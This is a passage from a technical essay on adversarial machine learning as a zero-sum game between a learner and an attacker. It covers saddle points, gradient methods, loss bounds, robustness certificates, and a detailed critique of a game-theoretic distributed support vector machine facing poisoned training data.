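No comparable method exists for general two-player games. Heyman and Gupta note that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for the whole class. The Lemke–Howson algorithm always finds an equilibrium of a two-player game but can take exponentially many steps. Even games only slightly more complicated than zero-sum ones can be this hard. The problem is PPAD-hard when the sum of the two payoffs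 takes three or more terms to write, where each term is a function of one player's choice times a function of the other's.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains the background in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Earlier polynomial-time methods, starting with Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, were only weakly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. For a reduced game, the number of operations now has a polynomial bound in the numbers of rows and columns, however many digits the table uses for K. This is unlikely to make much practical difference to these games, because estimates of attack costs rarely have many meaningful digits.

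OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so the textbook simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region, cannot always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts expects little practical effect, since real simplex software does not work that way and the smallest counterexample OpenAI constructed has an astronomical number of dimensions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, chance partly determines the next state and the players see every move, so the algorithm may help with some models of repeated attacks.

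The size of the table is usually a bigger obstacle than the linear program. A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has ten billion rows. One way to avoid building the full table is to start with a few models and attacks, solve the small game, add each player's best response to the other's current mixture, and repeat until neither player gains from the addition.

A grid also introduces an error. If every possible choice can be replaced by a grid point without changing K by more than ε, whatever the other player does, then neither player can gain more than ε by leaving the grid equilibrium. A list of known attacks has no such guarantee, because a new attack may be unlike any on the list. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the game between classifiers and input attacks finite and solves the resulting table by linear programming.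 The solution is an equilibrium for the table, and how well it approximates the full game depends on what the table includes.

### Gradient methods

For models with many parameters, the usual approach is gradient descent–ascent. At each step, the learner adjusts θ slightly to lower K, and the attacker adjusts a slightly to raise it.

This can fail even for simple games. Suppose K = wδ, whose saddle point is w = δ = 0. With step size η, the updates are w − ηδ for the learner and δ + ηw for the attacker. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η². Starting one unit away with η = 0.1, the players circle the saddle point and are 12 units away after 500 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the players still circle the saddle point without converging to it.

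One solution is to average each player's positions. The players keep circling, but the averages approach a saddle point if K is convex in θ and concave in a, the sets of choices are bounded, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. This works because the duality gap of the averages is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets per round, and gradient steps keep regret low under these conditions.

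In the extragradient method, each player instead takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to move from the original point. For K = wδ, each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance falls from 1 to about 0.08 in 500 steps. Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

Neither solution helps if K has no saddle point. In the squared-loss example with c = 1/2, both plain gradient descent–ascent with η = 0.1 and the extragradient method converge to w = δ = 0. This point is not an equilibrium, because the attacker could get a payoff of 1/2 by moving to −1 or 1. It is the maximin solution, which is right only when the attacker moves first.

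In a better method for this example, the attacker jumps to its best endpoint each time, while the learner predicts the average of all past attacks. The prediction then approaches 0, and the attacker uses −1 and 1 equally often. Here we must record each attack and how often it occurs, because averaging their positions would give 0, which is no attack.

### Local solutions for neural networks

With neural networks, K is generally neither convex in θ nor concave in a. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium under its conditions, but the learner's strategy may be a distribution over networks, which is hard to compute and takes a lot of resources to run. People therefore often look for a local solution instead, though "local solution" can mean several things.

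A local Nash equilibrium is a pair from which neither player can gain by a small change. A local minimax point is a setting θ paired with its worst nearby attack, where no nearby setting has a lower worst case over nearby attacks. A local maximin point reverses the roles. In the squared-loss example, w = δ = 0 is a local maximin point when c is between 0 and 1, but not a local Nash equilibrium, because any small change in δ raises K.

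A local minimax point may not be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game either. If K = −θ² + 4θa − a², the attacker's best response to θ is a = 2θ, which gives K = 3θ², so the learner's best commitment is θ = 0. But if the attacker stayed at a = 0, K would be −θ², and the learner could lower it by moving away from θ = 0. A local minimax point is a natural target when the attacker responds to a published model and K is the learner's actual loss.

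### Checking a proposed solution

The duality gap shows whether an algorithm has found a saddle point, and computing it takes two searches. Gradients close to zero or a training curve that has levelled off are not enough to show this.

1. Hold the learner's strategy fixed and look for the attack with the highest K. The increase over the current K is the attacker's best gain.
2. Hold the attacker's strategy fixed and retrain the learner from scratch. The decrease in K is the learner's best gain.

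The gap is the sum of the two gains. If a player randomizes, expected K replaces K, so step 2 retrains on the whole mixture of attacks. The results for the squared-loss example with c = 1/2 are as follows.

| Proposed solution | Attacker's best gain | Learner's best gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, δ = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| w = 0, δ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w = 0, δ = −1 or 1 with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

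The same searches also bound V, which lies between the lowest K the retrained learner can reach and the highest K the attacker can reach. In the top row, these bounds are 0 and 0.5.

Both gains are the same in the original game, by the basic proof. If merging the objectives with α = 1 required a ratio γ other than 1, the attacker's gain must be divided by γ to convert it to the attacker's own units.

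If either search stops at a local optimum, it underestimates that player's gain, so the computed gap can be small even when the true gap is large. Finding a profitable deviation proves that the proposed solution is not an equilibrium, but failing to find one confirms an equilibrium only if the search is exhaustive or convexity guarantees that any local optimum is global. If K is convex in θ, retraining can find the learner's true minimum. The attacker's maximum is harder to find because of the curvature of the usual losses, so it helps to start the search from many points and try several kinds of attack. A robustness certificate, which gives a proven upper limit on the damage, can replace the attacker's search.

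## What a saddle point tells the learner

A solution that passes these checks gives the learner a strategy and a value V. The learner's actual loss can be well above V, but V and the attack costs together bound it under every attack in the model.

At a saddle point (θ*, a*), the attacker cannot gain by switching from a* to another modification, so K(θ*, a) ≤ V for every a. Since K = R − C, it follows that

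R(θ*, a) ≤ V + C(a) for every attack a.

If the learner plays its saddle-point strategy, it loses at most V when there is no attack, because the attack cost is then zero. An attack a can raise the loss above V by at most its cost, C(a). At the attacker's saddle-point strategy a*, the loss is exactly V + C(a*). If the players randomize, the same statements hold for the expected loss and expected cost.

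In the running example, V is 1.5 and an attack costs 3, so the bounds are 1.5 and 4.5. A learner who uses each setting half the time reaches both bounds, with an average loss of (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 1.5 without an attack and (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 with one. The actual average loss of 3.5 is V plus the expected attack cost of 2. The loss in a single round can exceed 4.5, since a learner who draws θ1 loses 5 if attacked.

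The bound limits how far the loss can rise above V, which may differ from the loss on clean data. In the first spam example, V is 6, and the broad filter loses 4 on plain mail and 8 on disguised mail. The disguise costs the attacker 2 but adds 4 to the learner's loss, and the resulting loss of 8 is still within the bound of 6 + 2. If the attacker sometimes does nothing at equilibrium, as in the running example, the loss on clean data equals V, so an attack cannot add more to the learner's loss than it costs the attacker.

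### What the guarantee depends on

The derivation uses only one half of the definition of a saddle point: that the attacker cannot gain by switching. A similar bound therefore holds for any θ if we replace V with the largest K the attacker can reach against that θ. The minimax choice of θ makes this largest K as small as possible. The bound also holds if the attacker sees θ first, acts irrationally or has a different objective. If the learner randomizes, though, the bound holds only if the attacker cannot see the outcome of the draw.

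For an approximate solution, the learner can replace V with the current K plus the attacker's best gain. This sum is at most V plus the duality gap. The replacement is valid only if the search finds the attacker's best gain.

The bound holds even if the learner's estimate of the attack cost is wrong, as long as the learner uses the same estimate throughout. A learner who believes an attack costs 4 computes V = 0.83 and a bound of 0.83 + 4 = 4.83 under attack. If the true cost is 3 and the attacker always attacks, this learner loses exactly 4.83. But the wrong estimate makes the prediction of how often attacks will happen unreliable, and it may lead the learner to a worse strategy.

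If merging the objectives required rescaling, the bound becomes L(θ*, a) ≤ V + g(a), where L includes any penalties that apply only to the learner. In the spam game with γ = 3, V is 10 and g is three times the cost of the disguise. The bounds are 10 for plain mail, 16 for light disguise and 25 for heavy disguise, and the learner's actual losses are 10, 15 and 25. Each unit of disguise cost can therefore raise the learner's loss above V by up to 3.

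Equilibria with the same V can leave the learner with different losses. In the earlier example with a single model, the attacker can attack with any probability at equilibrium, so the learner's loss can be anything from 1 to 4. In a finite game, the range can be found by solving two more linear programs, which minimize and maximize the expected attack cost over the attacker's equilibrium strategies, and adding V to each result. A learner setting money aside for losses should plan for the larger figure.

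### Equilibrium strategies and security strategies

A security strategy minimizes the learner's worst-case loss whatever the attacker wants, which the equilibrium strategy does not always do. In the running example, the security strategy is to use θ2 every time.

| Learner's strategy | Loss without attack | Loss under attack | Loss against the equilibrium attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: θ1 or θ2 with equal probability | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
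| Security: always θ2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The equilibrium strategy does better if attacks happen less than two thirds of the time, and the security strategy does better if they happen more often.

To find a security strategy, the learner solves the minimax problem for R without the attack cost. Omitting the cost is correct here, though it would be a mistake if the goal were an equilibrium. The learner needs a list of possible attacks but no estimate of their costs.

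Game theorists have long disagreed about whether players should use their equilibrium strategies or the strategies that guarantee them the most. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe the dispute in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. It concerns games that John Harsanyi called unprofitable, in which players earn no more at equilibrium than they could guarantee themselves. In an example Harsanyi discussed in 1964, one player earns 1.5 on average at the only equilibrium. A different strategy guarantees that player 1.5, while the equilibrium strategy can earn as little as 0.4 if the opponent does something unexpected. Harsanyi defended the guaranteed payoff as the rational choice. Aumann and Maschler leaned the same way in 1972, and in 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such a game.

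A learner can face the same choice. Suppose a spammer can send plain text for free or put the text in an image at a cost of 2, and the learner can use a text filter or an image filter. The table shows the learner's loss.

| | Plain text | Image (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 2 | 8 |
| Image filter | 6 | 4 |

At equilibrium, both players choose each option half the time, and the learner loses 5 on average. But a learner who plays this strategy loses 6 on average if the spammer sends only images. By using the text filter a quarter of the time instead, the learner loses 5 on average whatever the spammer sends. This matches the equilibrium loss without relying on the spammer to play its equilibrium strategy.

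The argument for equilibrium is that the security strategy may not be a best response to what a well-informed attacker would do. If the learner uses the text filter a quarter of the time, the spammer earns 5 with plain text and 3 with images, so it sends only plain text. A learner who foresaw this would use the text filter every time and lose only 2. The spammer could foresee that too, and this reasoning stops only at the equilibrium. The learner's equilibrium loss is also never higher than its security level, the most it can lose with a security strategy. If it were higher, the learner could reduce its loss by switching to that strategy, so the original pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

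Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that strategically equivalent games can differ in the payoff a player can guarantee. In one of their games, each player earns 29 at the only equilibrium but can guarantee only 28. They then raise or lower each player's payoffs by 1, depending only on what the opponent does. The equilibrium and its payoffs stay the same, but each player can now guarantee 29. They prove that, in any finite two-player game, such adjustments can make each player's guaranteed payoff equal their payoff at any chosen equilibrium.

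Subtracting the attack cost from the learner's loss is the same kind of adjustment. The equilibrium strategy gives the learner its best guarantee in the reduced game but not in the original game, where θ2 does. Solving the minimax problem for K will therefore generally not yield the security strategy of the original game.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also find games in which both players do strictly better when both use security strategies than at any equilibrium. This cannot happen in the basic reduction, because the attacker's payoff is K in both games. Its security strategies are therefore also its equilibrium strategies, and the learner's equilibrium strategy is a best response to them.

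*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a compromise in which each player prepares for the worst opponent strategy within a certain distance of the one the opponent actually uses. A distance of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a large enough distance covers every opponent strategy. If the learner in the running example prepares for attacks to be up to 10 percentage points more frequent than they are, it is indifferent between θ1 and θ2 when the attack probability is 0.57 rather than 0.67. The learner still uses each setting half the time, but its average loss falls from 3.5 to 3.2 because the attacker attacks less often.

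### The hardest data to fit

At a saddle point, the attacker's strategy produces what statisticians call a least favorable distribution of data. θ* is a best fit to that distribution, so even a learner who knew the distribution in advance could not do better than θ*.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove this for a decision maker who knows only that the data's distribution belongs to a given set. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows it. At a saddle point, the opponent's distribution has the highest entropy in the set, so it is the hardest to predict. For the logarithmic loss, which is −log q when the forecaster assigned probability q to the outcome that occurred, this entropy is the Shannon entropy.

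When attacks have a cost, the attacker instead maximizes entropy minus expected cost. In the running example, the best-fitting model has a loss of 0.5 with no attacks, 3.5 when attacks happen two thirds of the time, and 4 when they always happen. Subtracting the expected attack cost leaves 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The attacker therefore attacks two thirds of the time, even though constant attacks would produce data that are harder to fit.

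Simulating the attacker's equilibrium strategy and training a model on the result works if there is a saddle point and only one model fits the data best. Grünwald and Dawid warn that it can fail otherwise. Suppose the learner must guess a coin flip and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The least favorable coin is fair, and every way of guessing does equally well against it, but only guessing heads and tails with equal probability is safe against a biased coin. Similarly, in the running example, θ1 and θ2 both have a loss of 3.5 against the equilibrium attacker, but a learner who always uses θ1 loses 5 under attack.

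The same problem arises in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, where the worst-case distribution has only two points and every prediction between them fits it equally well. Suppose all the original data are at 0, the learner is estimating the median, and the attacker can move the data by at most ε on average. If the attacker puts half the data at −ε and half at ε, every prediction between them is equally good against that distribution. The learner should still predict 0, because predicting x has a worst-case loss of |x| + ε.

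### A price on attacks or a budget

In many models, the attacker has a fixed budget instead of a cost for each attack. The learner's saddle-point strategy guarantees a loss of at most V + B for every budget B, though for some budgets another strategy has a lower worst-case loss.

A saddle point of the game with attack costs is also a saddle point of a game with a budget, if the budget limits the attacker's average spending over its random choices and equals what the attacker spends at equilibrium. No attack within this budget does more than V + B of damage, which is what the equilibrium attack does. The learner's equilibrium loss is therefore the most it could lose to any attacker with the same average spending. In the running example, the budget is 2 and the learner loses 3.5.

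To replace a budget with a penalty, we multiply the attack cost by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the attacker chooses to spend exactly its budget. In the running example, λ = 1 gives the original attack cost of 3.

| Average budget | Learner's best strategy | Worst-case loss | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Any mixture of θ1 and θ2 | 3.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
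| 2.5 | θ2 | 3.75 | 0.5 |

Such a multiplier exists here because the attacker can randomize, so each extra unit of budget adds no more damage than the one before. If the attacker couldn't randomize, the multiplier might not exist. Suppose one attack costs 1 and does 1 unit of damage, while another costs 3 and does 9. An attacker with a strict limit of 1 uses the cheaper attack. No λ leads to the same choice, because the cheaper attack is worth using only if λ is at most 1, and it beats the other only if λ is at least 4.

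The matching budget also changes with the learner's strategy. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that a penalty and a budget are equivalent for a broad class of risk measures, but the matching budget depends on the payoffs as well as the penalty. If we fix λ and retrain the model, the budget may therefore change.

A learner may also choose V and let the slope vary. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) discuss this approach, called satisficing, in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. The learner sets a target for the loss when its prediction is correct, then minimizes the rate at which the loss can grow with the prediction error. In the running example, if attack cost replaces prediction error, a learner with a target of 2 uses θ1 a quarter of the time. Its loss is then at most 2 + 0.75C(a), compared with 1.5 + C(a) at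 equilibrium. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under convexity and compactness conditions, some satisficing solution is also optimal for a fixed budget.

Their own method compares the learner's worst case at each budget with the best worst case of a learner who knew the budget, and minimizes the largest difference. In the running example, with average budgets from 0 to 3, the method uses θ1 two thirds of the time, which keeps the difference to at most 0.67. With the equilibrium strategy, the difference reaches 1 when there is no attack. A learner who knows nothing about attackers' budgets might reasonably prefer this method to either the equilibrium or the security strategy.

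### Certificates for trained models

The guarantee has a direct use in training models to resist altered inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker turn the original data distribution into another one. Moving a data point from z to z′ costs c(z′, z), usually the squared distance. The cost of the whole attack is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, known as a Wasserstein distance. The learner minimizes the attacker's best value of

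expected loss − λ × Wasserstein distance.

This is K with C equal to λ times the distance. The attacker can deal with each data point separately, so its best value is the average over the data of

φ(θ; z) = max over z′ of [loss of θ at z′ − λc(z′, z)].

For any budget ρ on the average movement cost, the certificate is

worst-case expected loss ≤ average φ on the training data + λρ + sampling error.

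The first term corresponds to V and the second to C(a). The sampling error arises because the learner has n data points rather than the whole distribution, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Apart from this error, the certificate is exact when ρ equals the amount the worst-case attack on the training data uses, just as the learner's actual loss equals V + C(a*) at a saddle point.

The certificate holds with high probability for every θ, λ and ρ at once. It therefore applies even if the model is not optimal, and the learner can choose a new λ after training. In the squared-loss example from the previous section, suppose the learner trains with c = 2 and predicts w = 0. If the attacker's average squared shift is ρ, the certificate is 2ρ. Recomputing it with c = 1 gives ρ, which is the exact worst case.

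Finding φ is the hard part. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the attacker's objective is concave and gradient ascent finds its maximum. A saddle point in single choices may need this same condition on the curvature of the attack cost. For networks with ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack is NP-hard, so they use smoother units.

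Sinha and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The certificate was almost exact near the attack budget used in training, but their plots leave out the sampling error. On MNIST, all the methods they compared got at least 99% of unaltered digits right, and theirs made the fewest errors under small attacks. With large budgets, λ is too small for the guarantee to apply, and other methods did better. They also caution that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical uses, because the sampling error grows with the model's complexity. A certificate for a particular set of test examples avoids this error but covers only those examples.

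### Finding the attacker's equilibrium distribution

The certificate requires only the attacker's best response to one trained model. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, look for the whole equilibrium. In distributionally robust optimization, the learner minimizes its worst expected loss over an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions close enough to a reference distribution. This is a game with a budget, so its zero-sum objective is R itself.

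Shafiee and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if the learner's set of choices is convex, its loss is convex in θ, and some continuity and growth conditions hold. The loss need not be concave in the data, for the same reason as with mixed attacks in the previous section. If the reference distribution has finitely many points, and the loss and movement costs have suitable shapes, solving a finite convex program gives both players' strategies.

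They also show how the attacker's equilibrium strategy differs from other best responses. In an image classification task, they computed a best response to the learner's equilibrium model and found altered images that could fool the algorithm but not people. The images from the attacker's equilibrium strategy could fool people too. The equilibrium strategy has to be hard for every model the learner could choose, so it cannot rely on the weaknesses of a single model.

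According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), when the reference distribution is Gaussian and the goal is to minimize the mean squared error of an estimate, the least favorable distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the reference is also Gaussian. Standard convex optimization methods can then find it.

The attacker's distribution is generally hard to update by gradient steps, because a step can leave the ambiguity set and returning to the set can be intractable. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) instead computes a new worst-case distribution for the current model at each step, then updates the model against it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) uses a similar scheme but moves the centre of the ambiguity set as new data arrive. Both methods compute the current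 model's worst case as they run, so the learner has a bound even if it stops early.

If the attacker's budget depends on the learner's choice, the game breaks the rule that neither player's options may depend on the other's. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) studies such problems and finds cases where the minimax is strictly larger than the maximin. In those cases, a minimax solution still limits the learner's loss, but only for the attacks that the learner's choice allows.

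### Attacks and losses outside the model

The bound V + C(a) applies only to attacks that the learner included when computing V. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) makes the same point about distributionally robust methods, which guarantee nothing if an opponent's behaviour moves the data outside the ambiguity set. But a very large set may make the worst case too high to be useful. Kurtz and van Parys consider this a particular problem for predictions from modern machine learning, which are often accurate but have no useful bound on their error.

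The bound also covers only the loss that R measures. If R is the error on poisoned training data, a low V does not guarantee a low error on clean mail later. A filter that limits the average number of spam messages delivered may still deliver one that does serious harm.

When someone discovers a new attack, the learner can check whether the old guarantee covers it by computing K for the current strategy under that attack. If K is at most V, the guarantee still holds. In the running example, suppose a new attack costs 1 and causes a loss of 3 under θ1 and 4 under θ2. The equilibrium strategy loses 3.5 on average, so K is 2.5, which is above V. The learner can keep its strategy and replace 1.5 with 2.5 in the bound, or add the attack to the table and solve the game again.

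## A full example: poisoned training data for a distributed support vector machine

A published reduction often involves more steps than merging two objectives, and an error in a later step can make the reduction wrong even when the merger is correct. Zhang and Zhu write out every step of their reduction, so it is a good one to check. In their game, the learner trains a support vector machine on data spread over a network, and the attacker alters the data at some of the nodes.

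A support vector machine sorts data points into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It gives each point x a score, w·x + w₀, and predicts the sign of the score. A point with label y has the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + w₀)).

A point with label +1 has no loss if its score is at least 1. Its loss is 0.6 at a score of 0.4, and 3 at a score of −2. Training minimizes the sum of these losses plus a regularizer, ½‖w‖².

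In a distributed support vector machine, each node has its own data and fits its own parameters. *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) gives the example of medical centres that train a diagnostic classifier together. A consensus constraint requires neighbouring nodes to have the same parameters, and because the network is connected, all nodes must end up with the same classifier. The nodes exchange parameters rather than data, but altered data at one node can still distort the classifier at every node.

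### The two objectives

The attacker controls k of the M nodes. It replaces each data point x at these nodes with x − δ, choosing a separate shift δ for each point. The squared lengths of the shifts at each node must sum to at most r², and the attacker incurs a penalty of c for each entry of a data point it changes. The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the network.

The learner minimizes

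R(θ, a) = ½ Σ‖w_v‖² + (M − k) × (hinge losses at clean nodes) + k × (hinge losses at attacked nodes, on the shifted data),

where w_v is the weight vector at node v. The attacker maximizes

R(θ, a) − c × (number of changed entries).

Zhang and Zhu also multiply the hinge losses by a constant, but they set it to 1 in all the 2018 experiments, so these formulas omit it.

The two objectives differ only by the attack cost, which does not depend on the learner's parameters, and each player's constraints restrict only that player. Merging the objectives, with the attacker's objective as K, therefore preserves the Nash equilibria.

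In the 2017 version, the learner also chooses a slack variable ξ for each data point, with ξ at least as large as the point's hinge loss, and the objective contains ξ instead of the loss. Zhang and Zhu call the two players' constraints uncoupled, but the attack appears in the learner's constraint on ξ. Taken literally, this formulation gives the attacker no reason to attack, because once the learner has fixed ξ, altering the data adds to the attacker's costs and cannot raise the rest of the objective. The 2018 version avoids the problem by putting the hinge loss itself in the objective.

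### Replacing the attacked hinge losses

K is hard to maximize because each attacked point has its own shift inside its own hinge loss. Zhang and Zhu simplify it with a theorem from robust optimization. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an opponent who can move the training points by a total distance of at most r. They proved that, if no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly,

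largest total hinge loss = hinge loss on the original data + r‖w‖.

Moving a point by δ changes its score by w·δ, so its hinge loss rises by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved. The distances sum to at most r, so the total hinge loss rises by at most r‖w‖. The opponent can reach this limit by choosing a point that already has a positive loss and moving it the full distance r in the worst direction.

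This result gives a new explanation of why regularization works. A penalty on the weights is exactly what a learner needs to prepare for a limited disturbance of the data. The theorem's penalty is on ‖w‖ rather than ½‖w‖², but with suitable constants the two penalties select the same classifier.

Zhang and Zhu use the same argument at each attacked node. They compute the hinge losses on the original data and add

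k w_v·δ_v − c × (number of nonzero entries in δ_v),

where the single vector δ_v stands for the whole attack on the node and has length at most r. One line of their proof treats the number of nonzero entries as if it shrank when the shift shrinks. The line should be an inequality rather than an equality, but it points in the direction the proof needs.

Three other problems are more serious.

The formula can overstate the loss when the data is separable. Suppose one point with label +1 is at 1, another with label −1 is at −1, and the classifier is w = 2 with no intercept. Both points are far enough outside the margin that moving one of them by 0.25 leaves both losses at zero, but the formula adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The proof assumes non-separable data at every attacked node, an assumption that can easily fail. In one experiment, each node has 40 images of digits, which are almost certainly separable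 if the classifier uses all 784 pixels. Apart from attack costs, the error matters only for weak attacks. If the attacker can push some point across whatever boundary the learner draws, the learner's best model always leaves a point with a score no better than 1, and the formula is exact for that model.

**The attacker's limit.** Xu and colleagues limit the total distance, whereas Zhang and Zhu limit the sum of squared distances, which lets the attacker do more by spreading the attack out. With N points at a node, the attacker can move each by r/√N, for a total distance of √N × r. If all of these points have positive losses, the damage before subtracting attack costs is √N times what the formula allows, or 7.7 times with 60 points. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Zhang and Zhu's set of attacks, although they state that it does. Replacing r with √N × r gives a safe upper bound, and limiting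 the total distance instead gives an exact formula.

With six nodes and one under attack, the original objective multiplies the losses at clean nodes by 5 and those at the attacked node by 1. After the replacement, it multiplies all the losses by 6 but still multiplies the attack term by 1. Relative to the losses at the attacked node, the attack term therefore has a sixth of its original weight. The proof keeps the weights fixed, so it does not justify this change. If the attacker controls every node, all the weights equal M in both versions, so this problem does not arise.

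A correct replacement would guarantee only that the attacker's best result against each fixed classifier is the same in both problems. The two minimax problems would then have the same solution, but the games could have different equilibria, because an equilibrium also depends on how the learner would respond to a fixed attack.

### From counting changes to measuring them

Next, Zhang and Zhu replace the number of changed entries with the l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the changes. This is a common way to make a problem convex, but it also changes the attacker's penalty. Changing one entry by 100 carries a penalty of c when changed entries are counted and 100c under the l1 norm.

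They then prove that minimax and maximin are equal, but the proof establishes a saddle point only for the relaxed problem. In that problem, the objective is convex in the learner's parameters and concave in the attack, and the attacker's set is convex and compact, so Sion's theorem applies. The original K does not meet these conditions, because the hinge loss is convex in the attack and the count jumps as soon as an entry changes.

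A small example shows that the original problem may have no saddle point. The learner has one weight w and no intercept, and minimizes ½w² plus the hinge losses of two points with label +1, one at 1 and one at 0. The attacker can move the points by a total distance of 2. In the relaxed problem, the attacker instead pays a penalty of 1 per unit of distance. The saddle point is then w = 1 with no attack, because moving a point can raise the hinge loss only by as much as the penalty.

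In the original problem, the attacker incurs a penalty of 1 for each changed point, however far it moves. If w = 1, the attacker can move one point by 2, which adds 2 to the loss for a penalty of 1. The learner's best response to that attack is a negative weight, which makes the attack lower the loss. No pair of single choices is an equilibrium. The learner's best single choice is w = 1/2, which keeps K at or below 1.625, whereas the relaxed solution w = 1 allows it to reach 2.5.

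### What the learner ends up solving

In the relaxed problem, we can work out the attacker's best response by hand. At one attacked node, the attacker solves

maximize b w·δ − c‖δ‖₁, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Here b is the coupling, the factor that multiplies w·δ, and it equals k in Zhang and Zhu's formula. The attacker gives each entry δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ, so that entry contributes (b|wᵢ| − c)|δᵢ|. If b|wᵢ| is below c, changing the entry does not pay and the attacker leaves it alone. It divides the distance r among the other entries in proportion to b|wᵢ| − c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible payoff is

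r × √(Σ (b|wᵢ| − c)₊²),

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

For example, let w = (0.5, 0.6), b = 1, c = 0.2 and r = 2. The positive parts are 0.3 and 0.4, and their Euclidean norm is 0.5, so the payoff is 1. The attacker shifts the first entry by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. This adds 1.56 to the learner's objective, and subtracting the attacker's cost of 0.56 gives the payoff of 1.

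Substituting this payoff into the minimax problem eliminates the attacker's maximization, so the learner minimizes the ordinary objective on the original data plus this penalty for each attacked node. The penalty applies only to weights larger than c/b. If the attack cost is zero, the penalty becomes br‖w‖, which is b times the penalty of Xu and colleagues.

The threshold encourages the learner to spread its weight over several features. Suppose two features carry the same information, the classifier needs a total weight of 0.3, and c/b is 0.2. Putting all the weight on one feature incurs a penalty, while putting 0.15 on each incurs none.

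Penalizing the size of the changes instead of the number of changed entries can greatly raise the threshold at which a weight is worth attacking. With a fixed penalty c for each changed entry, attacking a single entry is worthwhile whenever |wᵢ| is larger than c/(br). In one of Zhang and Zhu's experiments, b = 1, c = 0.01 and r = 10,000. The relaxed attacker ignores weights below 0.01, but the original attacker would attack weights as small as 0.000001.

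The penalty is convex, so a standard convex solver can find the learner's parameters without simulating an attacker. Any connected network forces all the nodes to agree, so the links between them do not appear in this problem. Given the data and the parameters, only the number of nodes and the choice of which to attack can matter.

### The alternating algorithm

Zhang and Zhu instead let the two players take turns. In each round:

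1. Each attacked node computes the best attack on its current parameters.
2. Each node updates its parameters, taking the attack and its neighbours' last parameters into account.
3. Each node sends its new parameters to its neighbours.
4. Each node adjusts a set of multipliers that penalize disagreement with the neighbours.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to split an optimization problem among several computers. Zhang and Zhu prove that these steps reach the learner's best response if the attack stays fixed. They then conclude that the whole algorithm reaches a saddle point, because one exists and each player keeps responding optimally. This does not follow, since players who take turns responding optimally can cycle forever.

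Suppose there is one weight, no data and no attack cost, so that K = ½w² + wδ with δ between −r and r. The saddle point is w = δ = 0. If w is positive, the attacker chooses δ = r and the learner responds with w = −r. The attacker then switches to δ = −r, the learner responds with w = r, and the cycle repeats.

The published algorithm moves the learner only part of the way in each round, but that is not enough to stop the cycle. If the attacker controls every node and they all start from the same nonzero weight, the updates settle into swings between plus and minus

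Mr/(1 + 4ηd),

where d is the number of neighbours of each node and η is a step-size constant, which Zhang and Zhu set to 1. Six nodes with two neighbours each swing by 0.67r in either direction. Six fully connected nodes swing by only 0.29r. The saddle point is zero in both networks.

Real data may dampen these swings, but the stopping rule could not detect them. Zhang and Zhu stop when the average error over 40 rounds has almost stopped changing, and a swing that repeats every two rounds leaves that average constant. A three-node experiment in the 2017 paper gives more direct evidence of a problem, because the attacked node had a much higher error than the other two. At a saddle point, all three would have the same classifier, so their errors on similar test data would be about equal.

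The algorithm also needs the original data at the attacked nodes, because it computes the hinge losses on that data and adds the attack separately. In poisoning, the learner usually trains after the attack and so does not have the original data. The method is therefore better suited to a learner who has trusted data and wants to plan for an attack.

### The experiments

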